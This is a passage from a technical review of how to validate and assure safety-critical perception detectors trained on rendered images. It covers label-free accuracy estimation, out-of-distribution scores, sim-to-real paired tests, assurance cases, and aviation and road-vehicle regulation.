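| CIFAR-10-C | Artificial noise, blur and similar flaws | 0.95 | 0.99 |
| OfficeHome | Visual style | 0.91 | 0.94 |
| DomainNet | Visual style | 0.84 | 0.43 |
| iWildCam | Location of wildlife cameras | 0.67 | 0.51 |
| TerraInc | Location of wildlife cameras | 0.37 | 0.42 |
| CelebA, worst group | Only blond men | 0.39 | 0.16 |
| CheXpert, worst group | Only X-rays of ill women | 0.05 | −0.53 |

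Both methods worked very well on artificial image flaws, which most earlier studies had used for testing. They did worse with new camera locations and worst on the subgroups that the models tended to get wrong, even though finding such failures matters most in a safety test. For example, models trained on CelebA had learned to associate blond hair with women, so they confidently labelled blond men as not blond.

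Another type of method compares the mix of classes a model predicts with the mix in labelled data. On CelebA's blond men, one such method had a rank correlation of −0.92, so it tended to rate worse models higher. This is probably because most people in the labelled data are not blond. A model that wrongly labels every blond man "not blond" therefore predicts a mix close to the one in that data.

*Label-Free Performance Estimation of Deep Learning Based Radar Detectors in Time-Varying Environments* (2026) includes a mathematical analysis of why methods based on average confidence tend to overestimate a detector's performance after conditions change. The proposed remedy uses the mix of classes in the training labels as its reference. When the training data is rendered, the developer sets that mix, and it may be very different from the mix on real streets.

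Object detectors need other methods, because they have to locate objects as well as name them. A typical detector first proposes many overlapping boxes, then keeps the most confident one for each object. *Automated Model Evaluation for Object Detection via Prediction Consistency and Reliability* (Yoo, Kwon and colleagues, 2025) uses the discarded boxes to estimate a detector's accuracy. When many confident boxes surround a confident final box, the detection is probably right. When a final box has low confidence but the discarded boxes cluster tightly around it, the detector has probably boxed something that isn't an object. The method averages these two signals over a dataset and converts them into an estimated mAP with a linear formula. Yoo and colleagues fit the formula on labelled photographs with added noise, blur and other flaws. Their estimates were more accurate than those of earlier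 methods.

One of those earlier methods, in *Bounding Box Stability against Feature Dropout Reflects Detector Generalization across Environments* (2024), measures how far the boxes move when random parts of the network's features are switched off. For vehicle detection, the paper fits its formula on 450 altered versions of nine datasets and tests it on a tenth, real dataset. A developer with only labelled renders would have to fit such a formula on renders, and neither study shows that it would then work on photographs. Both methods score only the boxes that the detector produces, so a pedestrian who triggers no box has no effect on the estimate.

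Rosenfeld and Garg (2023), in *(Almost) Provable Error Bounds Under Distribution Shift via Disagreement Discrepancy*, point out that no method can bound the error on new data without assumptions. They also found that earlier estimators overestimated accuracy most where the true accuracy was lowest. Their alternative gives a cautious upper limit on the error. It trains a second classifier, the critic, to agree with the developer's network on renders but disagree with it as much as possible on photographs. Then

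ε_real ≤ ε_syn + (disagreement on photographs − disagreement on renders) + √((n_syn + 4n_real) ln(1/δ) / (2 n_syn n_real))

where ε_real and ε_syn are the network's error rates on photographs and renders, n_real and n_syn are the numbers of images, and δ is the accepted chance that sampling error breaks the bound. Suppose the network gets 2% of renders wrong, and the critic disagrees with it on 1% of renders and 25% of photographs. With 10,000 images of each kind and δ at 0.05, the limit is 2% + 24% + 2.7%, or about 29%. That is loose, but far more informative than the bound by Ben-David and colleagues usually is for neural networks.

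The new bound assumes that the critic disagrees with the network at least as much as the true labels do. In Rosenfeld and Garg's experiments, the bound held almost without exception, even when accuracy had dropped by as much as 70%. Their benchmarks include VisDA, which trains classifiers on renders of 3D models and tests them on photographs. None of Yu and colleagues' 29 test sets involves a step from renders to photographs, so Rosenfeld and Garg's results are more direct evidence for renders. But the bound covers only the average error. The critic also uses features that the network has already computed, so it may not help if those features don't distinguish a wheelchair user from an empty pavement.

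### Flagging unfamiliar images

Out-of-distribution detection gives each image a score for how unfamiliar it is to the network. One widely used score is the energy,

E(x) = −log Σ exp(zₖ)

where zₖ is the network's raw output for class k. If the outputs for three classes are 8, 1 and 0, the energy is −8.0. If they are 1, 1 and 0, it is −1.9. Higher energy suggests that the image resembles nothing the network knows.

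This approach assumes that the images on which the network fails have high energy. A wheelchair that strongly activates the output for bicycles has low energy, so it isn't flagged. Real footage can also cause false alarms. A threshold that flags 1% of held-out renders may flag nearly every photograph because of sensor noise alone. Setting the threshold on ordinary real footage avoids this and requires no labels.

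Energy is not a reliable guide to accuracy either. One of the ten methods Yu and colleagues compared ranks models by average energy. Its score had a correlation with accuracy of −0.83 on artificial image flaws but +0.54 on the X-rays of ill women, so a developer without labels would not know whether a higher score meant higher or lower accuracy.

Unfamiliarity scores are more useful for deciding which footage to label. Given 100,000 unlabelled frames, a developer could have people label the 1,000 with the highest scores, to look for new kinds of failure, and another 1,000 chosen at random. The random frames are needed to estimate the miss rate, and can also reveal failures in frames with low unfamiliarity scores.

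### Using one renderer for training and testing

A simulator can produce 30,000 wheelchair users overnight, which is a large enough sample, but the test is circular if the same renderer also made the training images. A detector that relies on a rendering flaw, such as unnaturally sharp edges, will find all 30,000. The 3/n rule then bounds the miss rate only on that simulator's renders, not on real streets.

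The paired experiments support this concern, because simulated tests were less trustworthy for detectors trained on renders than for those trained on photographs. In the tests by Elmquist and colleagues, simulation was a good stand-in for reality only for the detector trained on photographs. In Chen and Negrut's tests, the difference between photographs and Principled renders was 0.226 for the detector trained on photographs and 0.381 for the detector trained on those renders.

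Testing with a different renderer may not be enough to find failures. The detector trained on Principled renders behaved almost the same on Hapke renders, with a difference of 0.051, so a developer using the Hapke renders as an independent check would have seen no problem. The two sets differed mainly in how the ground reflects light. A test set with separately built 3D models and a different simulated camera might expose more problems, but it could still share flaws common to most renders, such as a lack of dirt and clutter.

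### When simulation can stand in for rare dangers

Simulation helps developers look for failures because they can change one thing at a time. Hofmeijer and colleagues note that researchers have explored this use far less than training on synthetic images, and that its conclusions depend on how faithful and representative the simulation is. For safety, it matters whether simulated failures also happen in reality, whether simulated successes do too, and whether the simulation gets the size of an effect right.

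In *3DB*, Leclerc, Salman and colleagues (2021) tested the first two with a classifier trained on photographs. Their software renders objects in many poses and surroundings and records where the classifier fails. For example, the classifier recognised a coffee mug less often when the inside was visible. The researchers suspected that mugs in the training photographs usually contained coffee, so they rendered the mug with different liquids. With the viewpoint fixed, the classifier gave the same answer for every liquid in only 21% of cases.

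Leclerc and colleagues then used a 3D model of a real room to find, for each of several objects, five scenes where the classifier failed and five where it succeeded. They rebuilt these scenes in the room and photographed them. The classifier's result on the photograph matched its result on the render in 85% of cases. Agreement was lower for metallic objects such as a hammer and a drill, possibly because shiny surfaces are difficult to render.

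Agreement of 85% is good for finding weaknesses but far too low to prove safety. If the 15% disagreement rate were the same for simulated failures and successes, a classifier that passed every simulated test would still fail about one real test in seven.

*Generalizable Robustness Testing of DNN-Based Robotic Navigation Systems via XAI-Guided Search* (2026) shows a larger difference between the two uses in an experiment with a small robot that follows a track using its camera. The researchers searched in simulation for small changes to the camera image that would make the robot leave the track, then tried 60 of them on the physical robot. They ran each change twice in simulation and counted each run separately.

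| | Real robot left the track | Real robot stayed on |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated robot left the track | 58 | 3 |
| Simulated robot stayed on | 28 | 31 |

The real robot failed in 95% of the cases where the simulated robot failed, and in 47% of the cases where the simulated robot succeeded. The real track had tighter turns and less room to recover, which may explain some of the failures that the simulation missed. Ordinary driving would probably produce fewer of these failures, because the researchers had searched for harmful changes. They still conclude that success in simulation does not prove safety.

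Paired tests can put a limit on such hidden failures. Every real failure either also happens in simulation or doesn't, so

P(real failure) ≤ P(simulated failure) + P(simulated success and real failure)

A million simulated scenes can make the first term very small, but bounding the second requires real scenes paired with rendered copies. If 300 independent pairs contain no case where the detector succeeded in simulation and failed in reality, the 3/n rule bounds the second term at 1%. The total is then about 1%, no better than the bound from 300 real tests without a miss. Simulation can add many situations to a test, but this method can't show a failure rate lower than the number of real checks allows.

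The size of a simulated effect can also mislead. *Benchmarking the Robustness of Autonomous Driving to Environmental Illusions* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) used CARLA to create road scenes with misleading patterns, such as shadows, tyre marks and reflections that resemble lane markings. These occur in reality but are hard to collect in large numbers. The test set has 50,292 images of 14 types of illusion at five levels of severity. Seven lane detectors lost 5.3 points of accuracy on average, but the loss ranged from 2.5 points at the mildest level to 19.1 at the most severe.

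Most of these tests used detectors trained on clean images from the same simulator. Zhang and colleagues also tested detectors trained on three sets of real road photographs. On the simulated test, their F1 scores, which combine missed lanes and false ones, were between 48 and 58. Further training on clean simulated images raised the scores by 9 to 15 points. Since those images contained no illusions, much of the gain probably came from getting used to the simulator. The gain was about as large as the average effect of the illusions, which was 10.5 points. Zhang and colleagues nevertheless consider the gap between simulated and real images comparatively small. Their 100 human viewers rated the simulated images almost as natural as real ones, at 3.89 against 3.98 out of 5, so how realistic the images looked to people again did not show how differently a detector would respond.

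Some effects are much easier to simulate than others. *S2R-Bench* (2025) compares simulated and real sensor problems for detectors that combine a camera with laser or radar data. One simulation of brightness changes came within 2% of the real result, but simulated data for one radar gave results 369% higher than real data. In Fokkinga and colleagues' simulated copy of a Dutch intersection, night was much harder for the detector than it was on real video.

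Engineers from several companies, interviewed for *In the Driver's Seat* (2026), likewise judge a simulator by its purpose. A simulator good enough for testing route planning may be unsuitable for testing perception, because perception depends on materials, reflections and sensor behaviour. A few real tests can show whether an effect goes in the expected direction. *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (2026) reports more than 10,000 simulated scenarios and a limited set of experiments with a real vehicle, and the real experiments confirmed that performance fell. But agreement on direction is not enough if the developer needs to know how many pedestrians the system will miss.

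Developers can check a simulation of a situation too dangerous to film by comparing it with footage of a similar but safe one. To test for a wheelchair user crossing in front of a car at night, a team could pull a dummy in a wheelchair across a closed track, at several distances and under several lamps, and render a copy of each run. If the detector misses the dummy at about the same distances in the footage and the renders, the team has some reason to trust simulated variations such as a different wheelchair or a wetter road. If the detector finds the dummy only in the renders, more simulated crossings will not help until the team finds out why.

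## Safety evidence for models trained on renders

Safety engineers usually rely on an assurance case to decide whether a perception system's test results are good enough for it to go into use. An assurance case is a document that explains why a system is safe enough for a stated purpose. If the system learned from renders, the assurance case also has to show that nothing it learned from them will mislead it on real images.

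### Claims, arguments and evidence

An assurance case starts with a claim, such as "by day, on these streets and at up to 30 km/h, the detector finds pedestrians early enough for the car to stop". An argument breaks this claim into smaller claims that together imply it. Each smaller claim needs evidence, such as a test result or an inspection record. The case also states its assumptions, for example that every car will have the same camera as the test vehicles. An auditor can then check each step separately.

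*Landscape of AI safety concerns* (Schnitzer, Kilian and colleagues, 2024) proposes a method for building assurance cases for AI systems. Its example is a driverless regional train with a track detector, a network that labels each pixel of the camera image as track or not track. Accidents and other dangerous situations are rare on railways, so developers may need synthetic images for training and testing.

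The method starts with a list of known weaknesses of AI systems. For each relevant weakness, experts write requirements that a test or review can clearly confirm or reject. If the system fails a requirement, developers fix the problem and test again. One such weakness is inconsistent labeling. For example, one annotator might label only the metal rails as track, while another includes the whole track bed. To measure the effect of such errors, Schnitzer and colleagues suggest training the same network once on accurate labels and once on deliberately altered ones, then comparing the two versions.

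For synthetic data, they set two requirements:

|S_real − S_syn| ≤ ε₁

Δ(A_real, A_syn) ≤ ε₂

S_real and S_syn are the detector's mIoU on real and synthetic images. A_real and A_syn are the distributions of its activations, the values that neurons in chosen layers output for those images. Δ measures the distance between the two distributions. Experts choose the limits ε₁ and ε₂ in advance. Schnitzer and colleagues added the second requirement because a comparison of scores depends heavily on which images the two datasets contain.

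They use the train to illustrate the method and give no scores or values for the limits. They also don't claim that meeting these requirements would be sufficient evidence.

### Similar scores

The first requirement limits the drop from synthetic to real images, which can be small even for a detector that does badly on both.

Schnitzer and colleagues partly solve this with a separate robustness requirement. The detector has to reach a minimum score in every difficult condition in the operational design domain, such as fog, dust on the lens or partly hidden track. Real images of all these conditions are scarce, so they suggest altering real images, for instance by changing the brightness to imitate different lighting. The developer then has the original problem of showing that the images are realistic enough.

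*Towards Scenario-based Safety Validation for Autonomous Trains with Deep Generative Models* (2023) proposes making such test images with a generative network that keeps the rails in place while changing the operating conditions. This could cover more conditions than adjusting brightness, but it risks label drift, so an assurance case still needs a minimum score on unaltered real footage.

Differences in content can also hide a large gap. In this invented example, half of the renders but only a tenth of the real images show fog. The scores are averages over the images.

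| Weather | Score on renders | Share of renders | Score on real images | Share of real images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 90 | 50% | 80 | 90% |
| Fog | 70 | 50% | 50 | 10% |
| All | 80 | 100% | 77 | 100% |

The overall difference is only 3 points, although the detector loses 10 points in clear weather and 20 in fog. Schnitzer and colleagues warn that the two datasets must have similar proportions of weather conditions, objects on the rails and other content. However, developers can match only the properties they have thought to record. If neither dataset shows snow-covered track, the two match, but the test does not measure how the detector performs in snow.

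The limits also rest on expert judgement. Schnitzer and colleagues see no general rule for setting them and want specialists in AI, safety and railways to decide together. They caution that a fixed limit for one component can create false confidence, because its effect on the whole train's safety may be unclear. For example, losing one point of mIoU is probably harmless if the detector draws every rail slightly too thin, but if it follows the wrong track at a few junctions, the train could look for obstacles in the wrong place. Developers could instead start from the hazard and work out how far ahead the detector must follow the track for the train to stop in time.

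A detector can also pass or fail by chance. Suppose the measured difference is 1.5 points, with a standard error of 1 point. The detector meets a limit of 2 points, but the upper end of a one-sided 95% confidence interval is 1.5 + 1.64 × 1, or about 3.1 points. A stricter requirement would apply the limit to this upper end, which would make it harder to pass with a small test set.

### Similar activations

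To test the second requirement, the developer runs the detector on both datasets and compares the distributions of its activations. A large distance between them suggests that the detector processes renders differently from real images, even if its scores on the two datasets agree. This test needs no labels, so the developer can use far more real footage than when comparing scores.

However, similar activations on renders and real images do not show that the outputs are correct. If the detector can't recognise track under snow, it may respond to snow-covered rails as it does to an empty field in both kinds of image, so the activations match but both outputs are wrong. A network whose neurons output zero for every image would pass this test perfectly.

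The result also depends on how the developer compares the distributions. Suppose two neurons are each active for half of the renders and half of the real images. In the renders they are always active together, but in the real images one is active only when the other is not. Comparing each neuron separately would show no difference. But if the next layer detects track only when both are active, the network detects track in half of the renders and in none of the real images. Comparing every combination of neurons would reveal the difference, but a layer of 1,000 neurons that are either on or off has 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible patterns, so any practical measure has to leave out most of this information.

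A large distance can also be harmless. Early layers respond to noise and colour, which often differ between renders and photographs, but later layers may ignore these differences. Schnitzer and colleagues leave the choice of layers and distance measure open. Developers should choose both before testing so that they can't keep trying combinations until one passes.

The two requirements make up for some of each other's weaknesses. If the labels cover the whole track bed in the renders but only the rails in the real images, the activations may match, but the scores will differ. If the scores match only because the real images are easier, the activations may reveal the difference in content. Neither requirement reveals a situation that is missing from both datasets, so Schnitzer and colleagues call for a separate search for unknown conditions that reduce performance.

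Schnitzer and colleagues acknowledge that even a complete set of such requirements would not give the probability that the train causes harm. They see their method as one part of a larger assurance case. For a detector trained on renders, the other parts have to include direct tests on real footage.

### Guidance for aircraft

Rüter quotes the European Union Aviation Safety Agency's (EASA) AI task force, which recommends simulated data for designing and testing safety-critical networks because new images cost very little once the simulator exists. But the task force also warns developers never to use synthetic data for training or testing without analysing and reducing its biases, "no matter how realistic it looks". The warning fits the evidence that people's judgements of realism poorly predict how well a detector will perform.

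More detailed advice comes from a joint project of EASA and Daedalean, a company that develops flight-control software. Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues (2024), in *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II*, describe a development process that adds checks on data and training to the usual checks on software. Three of them matter particularly for networks trained on renders:

- An independent check establishes whether the data match the system's requirements, including whether they are complete and representative. A set of renders with no wheelchair users should fail this check if the system has to detect them.
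- Developers test the network again after preparing it for the aircraft's computer, because the conversion can change its accuracy. A good result on a workstation is therefore not enough.
- During flight, a monitor checks whether the camera images fit the distribution that developers identified from the requirements. Cima and colleagues consider this essential for any guarantee of performance on new images.

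The report is not binding and creates no expectations about future approvals. EASA published its first guidance for AI that assists people in 2021 and extended it to more advanced applications in March 2024. These documents set objectives, but *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) reports that no regulatory guidelines yet exist on the tools and methods for meeting them. Aircraft developers therefore have to justify using renders without an official test of whether the renders are good enough.

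### Rules for road vehicles

ISO 26262 covers hazards caused by faults in road vehicles, such as a broken sensor or a software error. ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise when a system works as designed but is not good enough for the situation, such as a detector that misses wheelchair users because its training images contained none. ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, adds guidance on AI in road vehicles, including the data developers use. Manufacturers can use these standards to support an assurance case, although none of them is a law.

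On 24 June 2026, a UN forum adopted the first global rules for fully automated driving systems. According to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026), manufacturers must show that their system poses no unreasonable risk and drives at least as well as a competent human. The evidence must come from simulation, track tests and real-road trials, and virtual test tools must meet strict credibility criteria.

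The rules rely more on the manufacturer's safety management, assurance case and monitoring after release than on strict pass/fail criteria, according to a co-chair of the group that drafted them (meeting records in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems*, 2026). GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) lists a June proposal that would also require manufacturers to document the scope and limitations of each set of simulation tools.

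Reports differ on when the rules take effect. UN News expected them to take effect about a month after adoption, while a summary in *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (The Straits Times, 2026) gives January 2027. The forum voted on two legal texts, a UN Regulation and a Global Technical Regulation, so the dates may refer to different texts.

An existing EU law shows what a credibility assessment involves. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) covers fully automated vehicles such as shuttles on fixed routes. The Commission has since amended it, but the original version requires a manufacturer that uses simulation as evidence to:

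- describe what the simulation is for, what it leaves out and how closely its results have to match reality;
- compare simulated and real results, using measures such as the detection rate;
- identify the settings that affect the results most;
- estimate the remaining uncertainty and add safety margins where necessary.

The approval authority reviews this evidence and can run physical tests. The assessment then defines the conditions under which the simulation counts as evidence. For example, a simulated camera might qualify for dry roads in daylight but not for rain at night. As in the train example, the regulation sets no universal limit on the difference between simulated and real results. UN rules for driver-assistance systems contain a similar annex on simulation.

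These requirements apply to simulation used for testing. The EU annex has no rules for the images used to train a network, so a manufacturer could train a detector on crude renders and still get approval if the finished vehicle performed well enough. This is reasonable in principle, because a vehicle's behaviour matters more than how its network learned, but it makes the choice of validation test especially important.

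The regulation lets manufacturers validate a simulated camera without running the detector. Such a test could show that the simulated camera reproduces blur and noise correctly, but not that a particular detector responds to renders as it does to real footage. The experiments by Elmquist and colleagues and by Chen and Negrut suggest that detectors trained on renders are especially likely to respond differently to the two. Manufacturers should therefore validate the simulation with the detector they intend to release, and repeat the validation after retraining it.

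The regulation also requires physical tests. The car has to avoid a pedestrian dummy crossing its lane at 5 km/h and a cyclist dummy crossing at 15 km/h, if its operational design domain includes such situations. These tests can expose a detector that works only on renders. The list of collision-avoidance tests includes pedestrians, cyclists, cars and motorcycles but no wheelchair user. The list is only a minimum, and the manufacturer still has to show that the vehicle is safe in other situations.

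The EU AI Act regulates training data more directly. Schnitzer and colleagues cite the 2021 draft, which required high-risk AI systems to be appropriately robust. The final Act of 2024 keeps this requirement and also requires training, validation and testing data to be relevant and sufficiently representative for the system's purpose. Renders must meet the same standard as photographs. However, these requirements do not apply directly to most cars, trains and aircraft, because the Act leaves the details to separate laws for those products.

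There seems to be no public record of an authority approving a safety-critical perception system trained mainly on renders, or of an investigation tracing an accident to such training. Approved systems may well have been trained partly on renders, since manufacturers rarely publish their training data in full. But without a documented case, nobody outside these companies can check how well pre-approval evidence predicted later performance.

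### Running silently beside a human driver

Developers can reduce the risk of an undiscovered failure by releasing a system in stages. They can first run it in cars that people drive, where it processes live camera images and records what it would have done but has no control over the car. This gives a detector trained on renders a large test with the real camera on real streets.

The developer still needs a way to find the detector's mistakes. One option is to save the footage whenever the driver brakes for something the detector did not report, but this finds only mistakes that coincide with braking. Suppose the test cars pass 500,000 pedestrians, of whom one in 200 uses a wheelchair, and the detector misses 40% of wheelchair users, or 1,000 of 2,500. If drivers have to brake for 2% of all pedestrians, they brake for about 50 wheelchair users, including about 20 whom the detector missed.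 The saved footage would not include the other 980 or so misses.

Those 20 cases may be enough to reveal the problem, but the developer also needs people to label a random sample of the footage to estimate how often it occurs. A second sensor, such as a laser scanner, can help find further misses.

Silent running can't show how other people would react to the automated car. If the system would have braked earlier than the driver did, the recording doesn't show whether the car behind would have stopped in time. Track tests and supervised driving have to cover such situations.

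### Limiting where the system works

The next stage is to release the system in a narrow operational design domain, for example on a few mapped streets in dry daylight. This brings real conditions closer to those the developer has rendered and tested. A smaller area is also easier to reproduce in a simulator and film thoroughly.

Driving more slowly can compensate for some weaknesses of a detector. A car that brakes at 6 m/s² after a delay of half a second needs about 23 metres to stop from 50 km/h, but only 5.4 metres from 20 km/h. If the detector reliably finds wheelchair users at 15 metres, the car can stop in time from 20 km/h but not from 50 km/h. If the detector never finds them, a lower speed only makes a collision less severe.

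Such limits work only for conditions that the developer can exclude, such as driving at night, and not for the presence of wheelchair users on a public street. The system also has to detect when conditions change. A car approved for dry weather has to detect the first rain and then stop safely or return control to a driver. If it relies on the camera for this, the developer has to test whether a network trained on rendered rain recognises real rain.

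### Monitoring inputs and correcting failures

After release, the manufacturer has to check whether real inputs still resemble the test inputs. A dirty lens, a new camera or new camera software can change the images even if the streets stay the same. Detectors of unfamiliar images can flag such changes, and the activation comparison from the train example could do the same. The reference should again be real footage, not renders.

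A monitor that checks every frame needs a very low false alarm rate. At 30 frames per second, one false alarm in 10,000 frames means an alarm about every five and a half minutes. Waiting for several unusual frames in a row reduces false alarms but delays real ones, and a car travelling at 50 km/h covers 14 metres during a one-second delay. Monitoring is therefore better suited to gradual changes, such as dirt building up on a lens, than to a person who suddenly appears in front of the car.

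The EU regulation also requires manufacturers to monitor performance on the road. They must report serious accidents without delay, and they have a month to report other safety problems that need correction. Every year, they must show that the vehicle performs as well as it did in the tests before approval. These reports can reveal failures that no one simulated, but if the system fails to detect a pedestrian who is not in the car's path, the failure may go unnoticed.

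When the manufacturer finds such a failure, it can add the labelled footage to the training set and render variations of the scene. If the system missed a wheelchair user, for instance, the manufacturer could render several types of wheelchair at different distances and in different light. It should keep some of the real cases for testing.

Retraining a detector to correct one failure can cause another. Suppose a detector misses 20 of 50 wheelchair users and 80 of 8,000 people on foot. After retraining, it misses 5 of the wheelchair users and 104 of the people on foot. Its miss rate for wheelchair users has fallen from 40% to 10%, but its total misses have risen from 100 to 109. The manufacturer has to decide whether the retrained version is safe enough to release, and can't rely on the old assurance case because its evidence comes from the network before retraining.
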